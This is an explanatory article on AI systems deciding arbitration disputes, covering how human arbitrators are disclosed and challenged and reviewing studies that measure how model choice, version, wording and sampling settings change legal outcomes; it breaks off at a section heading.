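# Disclosure and challenge of AI decision-makers in dispute resolution

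## AI decision-makers, and how human ones are disclosed and challenged

A company that loses an arbitration in which a language model wrote the decision may want to know which model it was and whether another would have decided otherwise. In an ordinary arbitration, the parties know the arbitrator's name and have usually helped choose that person. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might suggest bias, and a party who still doubts the arbitrator's fairness can ask for someone else.

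In arbitration, two parties agree, usually in a clause of their contract, to accept the decision of a private arbitrator, or a tribunal of several, instead of going to court. The decision is called an award, and courts will normally enforce it without asking whether it was right. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explains that under US federal law a court may cancel an award if the arbitrators went beyond their powers, misbehaved or showed bias, but generally cannot examine their reasoning. Because a party has few chances to correct a bad award, it matters a great deal who makes it.

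A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and writes new text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. Developers release models in families and replace them often. Each fixed release is a version, and a later version under the same family name may decide a case differently. The configuration is everything besides the model that shapes its output: the operator's instructions, any added training, the reference documents, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of words. A party who knows only the brand name therefore knows little about the system, because two services can run the same version with different instructions, and one service can change versions between the signing of the contract and the start of a dispute.

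### Three roles for AI

When AI is used as a research aid, it finds and summarizes material, and a person makes the decision. Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *A Human in the Loop*, give the example of Westlaw, a legal research platform whose AI functions work within a closed database of verified sources. They also report that in April 2026 a US appeals court removed a lawyer from a case after he filed briefs containing three quotations that appear in no legal authority. Westlaw's CoCounsel program had written the first drafts, and nobody had checked its output. An equally careless arbitrator could introduce similar errors into an award.

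When AI serves as a drafter, it writes a proposed decision that a human reviewer edits and signs. The most prominent example is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, a service for construction disputes.

When AI is the sole decider, it rules on the dispute itself, and no human has to agree with the result. Arbitrus, a private American service, offers this.

A human signature does not show which role the AI played, since a person can sign a draft after working on it for hours or only glancing at it. In LaPaglia v. Valve, Bloomberg Government reports, a claimant who lost in arbitration went to court and accused the human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A California federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

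### Arbitrus, a fully automated service

The founders of Arbitrus are Kimo Gandall, then a Harvard Law School student; Kenny McLaren, a computer scientist; and Brian Potts, a partner at the law firm Husch Blackwell. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) gave the launch date as 3 February 2025, and Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* confirmed the release. Their company, Fortuna Arbitration, set out the procedure in version 1.1 of its rules (2025).

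A claimant files online or by email, and Arbitrus notifies the other side, which has seven days to answer. The claimant may ask for seven more days to reply. Arbitrus can order the parties to exchange documents and schedule a hearing, though only in writing. It then rules within three days and makes an award within thirty. A human agent of the company signs the award on behalf of Arbitrus. Employees may review any of the work before it goes out, but they are required to review only rulings on certain motions that could end a case early, such as a motion to dismiss. The parties get written reasons if they asked for them in advance or if the arbitrator decides they are appropriate.

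A party who thinks Arbitrus went wrong can appeal to humans at Fortuna, but only on narrow grounds. The party can argue that Arbitrus did not follow the rules, invented a case or a fact, applied a rule with no bearing on the dispute, or relied on a source unrelated to the point. It cannot argue that Arbitrus weighed the evidence badly. Fortuna Arbitration gives the example of a broken vase and a video in which the culprit's face is obscured. If Arbitrus found the video sufficient, an appeal calling it insufficient would fail. The humans who hear an appeal can correct an award or order a retrial, but they cannot reverse Arbitrus on the merits.

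The main arguments for the service are its price and accuracy. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that the service cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but the fees in the company's rules vary with the size of the claim. A commercial claim of $75,000 or less costs $2,500 to file and $2,500 to close. A claim of $500,000 or more costs $10,000 to file and 1% of the damages, up to $250,000, to close. On damages of $20 million, the fees would total $210,000.

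Gandall and colleagues tested Arbitrus's accuracy by running it on 100 hypothetical disputes and grading its opinions. They found no invented authorities, no incomplete responses and two sources that did not support the point. This was a company's test of its own product, and it assessed citations. A model can cite only real, relevant cases and still rule for the side that another model would have ruled against.

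The standard contract clause commits the parties to Arbitrus "or other AI systems owned, licensed, or operated by Fortuna Arbitration", so the company chooses which system decides the case. Before anyone files the case, the rules also let the company sell either side a forecast of how Arbitrus would probably rule. The buyer does not have to tell the other side, and each party must presume that both have bought one.

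In their January 2025 paper, Arbitrus's founders (Gandall and colleagues) wrote that it did not issue advance rulings because US federal law prohibits partiality in an arbitrator, and whether such rulings would violate that prohibition was unsettled. A percentage forecast is weaker than a ruling, but a party with an 80% forecast has useful information about the tribunal that its opponent may not know.

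### Appointing a human arbitrator

The law on disclosure and challenge of human arbitrators has developed over decades. The most widely useful starting point is the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template for national legislation that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (1985), wrote and then amended in 2006. England has its own statute, the Arbitration Act 1996, and the United States has the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Model Law covers appointment, disclosure, challenge and replacement, in that order.

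The parties may agree on any method of appointment. If they don't, UNCITRAL's default is a three-member tribunal in which each side appoints one arbitrator and those two appoint the third. If a party or the two arbitrators fail to choose within thirty days, a court makes the appointment. The court must consider what is likely to secure an independent and impartial arbitrator and, for a sole or third arbitrator, whether to prefer someone whose nationality differs from both parties'.

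Institutions that administer arbitrations have their own methods for appointing arbitrators. According to Heep and colleagues, the American Arbitration Association draws up a list of candidates from its roster, sends out their résumés, checks the candidates for conflicts and appoints according to the parties' rankings. Since 2024 it has had an AI tool to help search the roster, but people still make the choice.

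The appointment process protects the parties' consent. Nobody has to arbitrate without agreeing to it, and that agreement covers the decision-maker, or at least the way of choosing one. A party may speak to a candidate beforehand, within limits. The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) treat a first contact as harmless if it concerns the candidate's availability and qualifications and does not address the merits of the dispute.

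### Disclosure, before and during the case

A party cannot meaningfully consent to an arbitrator it knows little about. Under article 12 of the Model Law, anyone approached about an appointment as arbitrator must disclose any circumstances "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality or independence. Impartiality concerns the arbitrator's attitude to the two sides, while independence concerns ties to them, such as money, employment or family.

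In English law, section 23A of the Arbitration Act 1996, added by section 2 of the *Arbitration Act 2025*, imposes a statutory duty of disclosure in arbitrations that begin on or after 1 August 2025. A person approached about an appointment as arbitrator must tell whoever approached them, as soon as reasonably practical, of circumstances that "might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality. After appointment, the arbitrator owes the same duty to the parties. The duty covers facts the arbitrator ought reasonably to know as well as those actually known, and the parties cannot agree to exclude it.

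The International Bar Association's guidelines are not binding by themselves, but practitioners use them as a default, and many institutions and courts refer to them. An arbitrator who follows them discloses anything that may raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties", and discloses when unsure. Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* points out that the English test is different, because it depends on what a fair-minded outsider would think. A party who is quick to doubt can therefore expect more disclosure under the guidelines than under the statute.

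The guidelines are best known for their traffic-light lists, which sort common situations by seriousness.

| List | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Red, non-waivable | The arbitrator is an employee of a party, or has a significant financial interest in the outcome | The arbitrator may not serve, even if both sides agree |
| Red, waivable | The arbitrator has advised a party on the dispute, or works at the same law firm as a party's counsel | The arbitrator may serve only if everyone knows of the conflict and all parties expressly agree |
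| Orange | A party has appointed the arbitrator two or more times in the past three years | The arbitrator must disclose the fact, and a party that does not object in time accepts it |
| Green | The arbitrator holds an insignificant number of shares in a party listed on a stock exchange | The arbitrator need not disclose it |

The lists illustrate the general standards, which prevail over them. An arbitrator is in principle identified with their law firm or employer, though how much this matters depends on the facts. Someone who controls a party, or who has a direct economic interest in the award, may be treated as that party. This could include a company that funds a claim in return for a share of the winnings. Secretaries and assistants to the tribunal owe the same duty of impartiality as the arbitrators. Each party must also make reasonable enquiries and report any relationship it has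 with the arbitrator, including through its lawyers.

Under the Model Law, an arbitrator's duty to disclose new circumstances "without delay" continues throughout the proceedings, because a person who had no ties in January may take on a new client in June. Some arbitrators ask the parties to waive future conflicts in advance, but the International Bar Association says such a waiver does not release them from disclosing a conflict once it arises.

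Confidentiality can prevent disclosure, since the fact to be disclosed may concern someone else's private arbitration. Under the guidelines, an arbitrator who should disclose a fact but is not allowed to must decline the appointment or resign. The UK Supreme Court was slightly more accommodating in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020). It held that the arbitrator needs the consent of the people owed confidentiality, but that a court can sometimes infer this consent from the arbitration agreement and trade custom. Lady Arden added that an arbitrator can usually describe another appointment in outline, naming only the party common to both cases.

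An arbitrator who discloses a fact and stays on the case believes they can be impartial despite it, so the disclosure is not an admission of bias. It lets the parties judge for themselves whether to accept the arbitrator, ask for more detail or object. Disclosure makes the parties' consent informed, and it protects impartiality by revealing possible bias while there is still time to act.

### Challenge and ruling

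A party that objects to an arbitrator can bring a challenge, a formal request to remove the arbitrator. In article 12, UNCITRAL allows a challenge only if there are justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence, or if the arbitrator lacks a qualification the parties had agreed on. A party may challenge an arbitrator it appointed only for reasons it learned of after the appointment.

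Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 13 gives a party fifteen days to send the tribunal written reasons for its objection, counted from when it learns who sits on the tribunal or learns of the fact that prompted the objection. The UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which parties can adopt by contract, also allow fifteen days, according to ICSID's *Challenge of Arbitrators*. The International Bar Association allows thirty days, after which the party has waived the objection, and this limit also applies to facts that a reasonable enquiry would have turned up. These limits stop a party from holding back an objection until it sees whether it has won.

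The arbitrator may then step down, or the other side may agree to the removal. If neither happens, the tribunal decides. A tribunal under the Model Law can be a single person, so a sole arbitrator may end up ruling on their own removal. But a party whose challenge fails has thirty days to take it to a court or another authority that the state has named, whose decision is final. While that decision is pending, the tribunal, including the challenged arbitrator, may continue the case and even make its award. This guards against challenges meant only to stall, but some work is wasted if the challenge later succeeds.

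A party challenging an arbitrator for bias needs to show only an appearance of bias. Under the International Bar Association's guidelines, doubts are justifiable if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would think it likely that something other than the merits might influence the arbitrator. English judges ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Both tests are objective, so a party's sincere suspicion is not enough to satisfy either. The UK Supreme Court observed that applying the English test does not require anyone to "make windows into men's souls". A party alleging apparent bias also does not have to prove that the arbitrator caused it substantial injustice.

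The Halliburton case shows that an arbitrator can breach the duty to disclose without meeting the test for removal. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, Halliburton, which had provided cementing services there, settled the claims against it and asked its insurer, Chubb, to pay. Chubb refused, arguing that the settlement was unreasonable, and the dispute went to arbitration. Each side chose an arbitrator, but they could not agree on a chairman, so the High Court appointed Mr Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. He later accepted two more appointments arising from the same disaster, one of them from Chubb, without telling Halliburton.

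When Halliburton found out, it applied to remove him. It objected more to an imbalance between the parties than to his character. Chubb could put arguments and evidence to him in the second case and learn how he responded, while Halliburton did not know that case existed.

The High Court saw no reason for concern and so nothing to disclose. The Court of Appeal thought that Mr Rokison should have disclosed the appointments but that no fair observer would suspect bias. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result, partly for different reasons. It held that disclosure is a legal duty, not merely good practice, and that he had breached it, but it did not remove him. The law on disclosure had been unclear at the time, and the other cases had begun months later. Those cases were also likely to end on a preliminary issue, as they did, and he had said he would consider resigning from them if they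 did not. The judges found no secret financial benefit and no basis for inferring unconscious ill will.

Timing explains much of this outcome, because the judges assessed the duty to disclose as of the moment it arose, but the appearance of bias as of the removal hearing. By then, Mr Rokison had given a courteous and plausible explanation. An arbitrator can therefore breach the duty and remain on the tribunal, since the observer weighs a failure to disclose alongside other factors. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, which intervened in the case, had argued that a failure to disclose could be enough on its own to show an appearance of bias.

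The grain and feed association GAFTA and the London Maritime Arbitrators Association took the opposite view, telling the court that their members draw on small pools of specialists, who routinely hear several disputes from one incident. The court accepted that custom in a field affects what arbitrators need to disclose. That seems right for traders who know the custom, but much less reassuring for newcomers unfamiliar with it.

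In the United States, the leading test applies after the award. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate (set aside) an award for an arbitrator's "evident partiality". The main authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Cas. Co.* (1968). A subcontractor claimed money for a painting job. Each side picked an arbitrator, and those two picked a third, an engineering consultant. The main contractor had occasionally hired the consultant and paid about $12,000 in fees, without the subcontractor's knowledge. Two lower courts let the award stand, but the Supreme Court reversed.

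The justices agreed more on the outcome than on the rule. Steptoe's *Vacating Arbitral Awards* counts a plurality of four, a concurrence of two and a dissent of three, and notes that the Court has not tried to define the term since. Two readings have developed. One requires only that the arbitrator "might reasonably be thought biased", while the other requires that a reasonable person "would have to conclude" that the arbitrator was partial. SCOTUSblog lists a later petition, from the Second Circuit, for the Supreme Court to choose between them.

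Most federal appeals courts use some version of a reasonable-person test and rely on Justice White's concurrence, according to Financier Worldwide's *The 'evident partiality' standard under US arbitration law*. In practice, a court could easily vacate an award over a modest undisclosed business tie under the first reading and uphold it under the second.

An early ruling on a challenge is better for almost everyone than a late one. The official comment to the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, a model statute for American states, favours having informed parties settle questions of partiality early, because there are legal and practical limits to what courts can police once an award exists (comment as printed by the Maine Legislature). A prompt challenge before a neutral authority protects impartiality most directly, since it can remove a decision-maker whose impartiality is in doubt. It also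 protects confidence in the result, because a loser who had a fair chance to object, whether or not they used it, has less reason to think that the process was rigged.

### Replacement

If the arbitrator leaves, article 15 of the Model Law requires the parties or institution to appoint a substitute under the rules that governed the original appointment. A party that picked the departing arbitrator therefore picks the replacement, and its consent carries over to the new tribunal. The other side gains no say in that choice by winning the challenge. The article does not settle whether the new tribunal must repeat earlier hearings.

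The rules make it easier for an arbitrator with an arguable conflict to step down. Under UNCITRAL's text, neither a withdrawal nor the other side's agreement to a removal counts as accepting that the challenge was valid. Since the UK's 2025 Act, an English court can make an arbitrator pay the costs of removal proceedings only if the arbitrator acted in bad faith, and an arbitrator who resigns is liable only if the resignation was unreasonable.

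A replacement arbitrator has to make their own disclosures, and the parties can challenge them like any other arbitrator. If a court sets aside an award and sends the dispute back to the same tribunal, the International Bar Association calls for the arbitrators to disclose again before they resume.

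## Testing whether the choice of model changes who wins

A party that challenges a human arbitrator usually points to a tie, such as an old client or an undisclosed appointment. A language model may have ties too, through the company that runs it, but a party can also examine the model for a disposition, meaning a stable and measurable tendency to decide a class of cases in a certain way. Nobody can find a disposition by reading a single award, so someone has to give the same case files to two models, or to one model several times, and count who wins.

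### The Lemon experiment

Kleros, a platform that resolves disputes with randomly selected panels of crowdsourced jurors, ran a comparison of this kind in 2026, and Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports the results. The cases were complaints about unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some of its complaints to Kleros. The researchers gave 99 of these cases to two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same instruction files and the decision rules that the human jurors had received.

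ChatGPT found for the consumer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude in 14. The researchers then ran the same files through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases. Of the 11 that changed, 10 moved from the consumer to Lemon and one moved the other way, so Opus 4.8 found for the consumer in 5 cases.

| | Opus 4.8 finds for the consumer | Opus 4.8 finds for Lemon | Total |
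|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 finds for the consumer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7 finds for Lemon | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

The 89% agreement rate is high partly because Lemon won most cases under either version. Two versions that picked 14 and 5 winning consumers at random would still agree about 82% of the time. Yet ten of the 14 consumers who won under Opus 4.7 would have lost if their cases had arrived after the update.

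### Could chance explain the shift?

Changing the model version will nearly always change the outcome of some cases. It matters more whether those changes favour one side. We can test this with McNemar's exact test, a paired test that compares each case's outcome under one version with its outcome under the other.

The test leaves out the 88 unchanged cases because they give no information about direction. If the two versions had the same tendencies, each changed case would be like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to move towards the consumer as towards Lemon. Eleven tosses can fall in 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely ways. In one of these every case moves towards Lemon, and in 11 all but one do, so the probability of a split at least as favourable to Lemon as 10 to 1 is 12/2,048. Nobody had predicted which side would gain, so the test also counts equally lopsided splits towards the consumer,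 which doubles the probability to 24/2,048, or about 0.012.

If the versions had the same tendencies, a split this uneven would turn up about once in 85 such experiments. That is fairly strong evidence of a shift towards Lemon, but the size of the shift is much less certain. The best estimate is nine cases in 99, or 9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points.

The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is harder to test because the article does not report whether ChatGPT's three winning consumers were among Claude's 14, but chance is a poor explanation either way. If all three were, the models differed on 11 cases, all in the same direction, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is about 0.001. If none were, the split was 14 to 3 and the probability is about 0.013.

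### The burden of proof in a 60-dollar dispute

One of the cases whose outcome changed concerned a payment of about 60 US dollars to an online processor. The customer disputed it, pointing out that the card had been dormant since 2022 and that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the charge to them.

Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong prima facie case of fraud, one that should succeed unless the other side rebuts it, and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but still found for Lemon. It reasoned that a weak defence does not relieve a claimant of the burden of proof, and that a charge through a legitimate processor was more consistent with a data breach at a third party than with a proven failure by Lemon.

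A human arbitrator could have made either decision. The two decisions differ on who should lose when evidence is missing. Lemon presumably has the authentication records, if any exist. Across many cases, a decision-maker will help customers if it counts missing records against Lemon, or help the company if it counts them against the claimant, without any ill will towards either side.

Wolters Kluwer reports that, across the changed cases, Opus 4.8 held claimants more strictly and consistently to the documents they had submitted. The one case that moved towards the consumer did so by the same logic. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour, which is more surprising because many legal systems read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it.

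Lemon's customers bring the claims and Lemon defends them, so the experiment cannot distinguish a lean towards companies from a lean towards whichever side is defending. The difference would matter if a company used Opus 4.8 to pursue unpaid bills, because the same strictness about proof might then help the consumer.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

All 99 cases came from one company and one narrow type of dispute. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Federico Ast founded and runs Kleros, William George is its research director, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros presents Lemon as a client on its website. The article recommends large panels of models chosen by a robust random process, which is close to what Kleros already does with people. None of this makes the counts wrong, but someone without a stake should repeat the work.

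The article doesn't say how many cases the human jurors decided for the consumer, only that Claude's 14 was closer to their result than ChatGPT's 3. The jurors must therefore have found for the consumer in at least nine cases. Their total could be nine or forty, and readers would judge all three models very differently depending on which it was.

The researchers also reported no repeat runs of a single version, so nobody can tell how many of the 11 changes would have appeared if Opus 4.7 had decided the cases twice. The exact test deals with part of this problem, because random variation should move cases in both directions about equally, but it assumes that the cases were independent. If a model worked through many files in one session and carried an early view of the burden of proof into the later ones, the 11 changes could be a single change repeated across cases. A few repeat runs, with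 each case in a fresh session, would settle the point with little extra work.

### Larger gaps in other legal tasks

A much larger study found a wider gap, though on a question of advice rather than judgment. Suppose a seller has promised goods to one buyer and another offers far more for them. The seller could break the contract, pay the first buyer enough to leave them no worse off, and still make more money. Lawyers call this efficient breach and have argued about it for over a century. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a duty to keep a contract meant only a prediction that you must pay if you don't. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that money alone cannot repair.

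In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes how he and Matthew Krzus put this choice to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated that breach becomes profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic does not explain the difference. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, suggests that the developers may have built in different moral limits.

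The wording of the contract also affected the results. Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance the sum a party must pay for breaking the contract, raised the rate of advice to breach by 8.9 points on average, as if a stated price made breach more acceptable. Psychologists have found the same reaction in people.

The most useful result for a tester is that a one-sentence instruction to act as the client's attorney raised the breach rate for Claude Opus 4.1 by 24.4 points, lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21.0 points and left GPT-5 at its ceiling. A party therefore cannot assume that a model's lean under one set of instructions will hold under another.

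The study covers variations on a single question, so its size makes the findings on that question more precise but adds very little evidence about contract law in general. It also does not show who would win an arbitration, because advice to breach is based on the assumption that the seller will pay damages, and a model that recommends breach might well award them in full.

Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran test something closer to deciding a case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused materials that other scholars had given to 31 US federal judges about an appeal against a war crimes conviction. In the version each judge read, the defendant either showed remorse or mocked the tribunal, and precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times.

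GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. Law students who had read the same file behaved much more like the model. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which is a reason for caution about relying on decision-makers' explanations of their own decisions, including Opus 4.8's in the Lemon cases.

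When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on other models, changing only the temperature, a sampling setting, altered the result. GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent at a temperature of 0.7, but at 1.0 it tended to follow the precedent and also responded to sympathy.

The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute with $500,000 at stake. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car her friend is driving, and her non-economic losses are $750,000. Kansas law, as the file presents it, caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court would apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court would apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran treat as the state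 where both people lived.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case gave it 52% of the time. Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, gave it 50% of the time.

GPT-4.1's 50% score reflects a systematic error rather than guessing. It always applied the law of the state where the parties lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. The experimenters set the parties' home in Kansas in half the cases and in Nebraska in the other half, so overall GPT-4.1 favoured neither the injured passenger nor the driver. A tester who counted only wins and losses would have found nothing wrong with it. In a real Wyoming case, the choice between these two models could have been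 worth half a million dollars.

The perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that differences between models may be disappearing on questions with a clear rule and a complete file. The Lemon experiment used even later models and found a clear gap between them, probably because its cases depended on missing evidence and vague terms, where the rules leave more room for judgment.

### One model, two answers

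A tester needs to know how often a single model's answer changes when the same question is repeated before attributing a difference in outcomes to the choice of model. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals on which the judges had split, each condensed into three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness. The winner still varied between runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5.

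A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave the same arguments different weight from one run to the next. The questions that produced inconsistent answers also differed between models, so a dispute that one model decided the same way 20 times could split another model's answers almost evenly.

These are old models and deliberately hard cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested more recent systems and reports that 2% to 9% of verdicts changed when the test only repeated the question or added a meaningless string of characters. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the two studies measure instability differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed. If a model changed its verdict in 5% of runs, spread evenly over all questions, their method would count about 64%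 of the questions as unstable.

Rewording a question can change a model's verdict more than repeating it does. In an earlier experiment, the law professor Jonathan Choi put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 different phrasings. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed the numbers to find how often the verdict changed. On two of the questions it changed in at most 1.8% and 3.0% of phrasings, and on a third in 2% to 9%. On the remaining two it changed in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%, so the phrasing could practically decide the case. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models were similarly inconsistent when judging the ordinary meaning of legal language. Some of them gave nearly the same answer whatever the facts, and a model that does this is useless as a judge even though its answers are stable.

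The order in which the parties are presented can also affect who wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal decision-makers and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The best recent models are far more consistent on general judging tasks. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), swapping the order on a hard set of questions changed 2.2% of verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10.5% for GPT-5.4 and 38.0% for the older GPT-4o-mini. These results are a reason to expect improvement in arbitration, but the tasks were not legal disputes, so models still need to be tested on those.

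### Why a gap does not show which model is wrong

If a test shows that one model favours consumers more than another, the choice between them matters, but the test does not show which model is biased. In the Lemon cases, ChatGPT may have been too hard on customers, Claude Opus 4.7 may have been too generous, or both may have erred in the same direction, since nobody has established how many of the 99 customers deserved to win.

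The law may not determine which result is correct. Posner and Saran at first followed the earlier researchers in calling any departure from the expected result an error, but they later doubted that the South Dakota test always points to the state where the parties lived, since the materials allow a court to depart from it for several reasons. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident may have exercised judgment instead of making a mistake. The judges also chose the capped damages less often than the expected answers required, 31% of the time instead of 46%, perhaps because they thought the cap unjust. People who want judges to follow rules strictly will prefer GPT-5's record, while those who think good judges soften a harsh rule may prefer the humans. After the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran concluded that no objective standard could show who had decided better.

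Agreement among models doesn't prove much either. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study of split appeals, any two models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, but each matched the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three models agreed fairly well with each other when they graded legal reasoning about European human rights cases, but all three correlated weakly with the human graders. Models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they can share a bias that comparing them won't reveal.

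Some differences between models do show which one is wrong. GPT-4.1 ignored Wyoming's rule in every Wyoming case, which was wrong by any ordinary standard because the rule was in the file and left no room for choice. A claim that a model erred must rest on something outside the models, whether a clear rule, a known fact or a human decision that both parties accept as a benchmark.

### Fixing the cases and the configuration

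A party or institution that wants to run its own test should first choose cases that resemble the disputes the model will decide, because a lean toward one side in 60-dollar card claims may not exist in construction disputes. The set should include close cases as well as easy ones, since every competent model will decide the easy ones alike, and easy cases alone will hide a lean. Published decisions are riskier to use because the model may have been trained on the case and its outcome. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names for this reason, but a famous dispute may still be recognizable. Closed files with the personal details removed are safer.

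The tester should write down in advance which outcomes to count and which side they suspect the model favours. Someone who tests twenty categories of dispute can expect one to show a statistically significant lean by chance, and a party preparing a challenge has a motive to report only that one.

The tester must use the model version and configuration that will decide real cases, keep both fixed throughout, and should record both in full. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, for example, list "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" rather than GPT-4o. Even the role that the instructions give the model can matter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports 960 predictions for each of 500 contestable criminal cases, made using 20 models and 12 juror profiles. All 960 agreed in only three cases. An outsider who lacks the operator's instructions can test the underlying model but not the service.

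The test should also require the same kind of output as the real task. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, put a sexual assault case to three models. The models gave an average probability of guilt of 63.6 out of 100, higher than the 58.8 human mock jurors had given, but returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, against 49% for the jurors. The models would therefore have looked harsher than people in a test based on the ratings but more lenient in one based on the verdicts.

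### Repeating and swapping

Next, the tester measures the noise by running each case several times, perhaps ten, in separate sessions and recording how often the verdict changes. *Jagged Judges* sets out a convenient routine: ten plain repetitions at temperature zero, ten more with a random string added, and one run with the arguments in reverse order. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let the user lower the temperature, and a service may choose not to, so the tester should also repeat the cases at the setting the service uses.

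*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) shows why repeat runs under unchanged conditions have to come before any comparison. In a test on legal documents, a model called Jev changed four answers out of 90 when the researchers altered the conditions, and also four when they altered nothing. Without the repeat runs, ordinary variation would have looked like an effect of the altered conditions.

The swaps then show what the model is responding to. Each of them changes one feature of the file and leaves everything else alone.

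- Reversing the order of the two sides' arguments should never change the result.
- Exchanging the parties' names, or replacing a well-known company with an invented one, should not change it either. If it does, the model is reacting to identity.
- Rewriting the dispute so that the company claims and the consumer defends is more difficult, because the burden of proof moves too and the right answer may move with it. It is still the only swap that could separate a lean towards companies from a lean towards defendants, which the Lemon experiment could not do.

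Sun and colleagues used this method to test the effects of the defendant's race and social status, among other features, collecting 32 responses from each model for each combination. The models judged white defendants more harshly, as the human mock jurors had. The tester should submit the original and the swapped file separately, as Sun and colleagues did in their main experiment, because a model given both files together can easily detect the only difference and treat them alike.

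If an invented individual replaces a bank, the model may also infer that the party has less money, fewer records and no legal department. Testing a harmless edit helps to separate the effects of such inferences from the model's general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of eight specialized decision models, added a neutral note to some prompts for comparison. Relative to adding the note, changing the order multiplied the odds of a different verdict by 4.7, and changing the emotional tone multiplied them by 18.3.

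### Comparing with people

Human decisions on the same files are the most expensive part of the test and the hardest to do without. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 numerical questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people, such as how long a landlord's notice should be. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but clustered much more tightly, and some leaned towards companies and the government. The typical model allowed an employer to bar a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, while the typical person allowed 6. The typical model put a reasonable share of profits for a car manufacturer to spend on extra safety features at 5%, and the typical person put it at 15%. The typical model allowed 90 days' detention for an immigrant before removal, and the typical person allowed 10.

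Comparing those models only with each other would have missed much of this, because they leaned the same way. But the human answers do not prove the models wrong, because the respondents were members of the public who had no case files, and public opinion is not the test for some legal questions.

For arbitration, the best comparison is with several experienced arbitrators who decide the same files separately, without seeing the model's answer. The federal judges in both of Posner and Saran's comparisons disagreed widely among themselves, so the tester needs several arbitrators to see whether the model falls within the normal range of disagreement. Past awards are cheaper but less reliable, because the arbitrator may have heard witnesses or read documents that are not in the file.

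### How many cases are enough?

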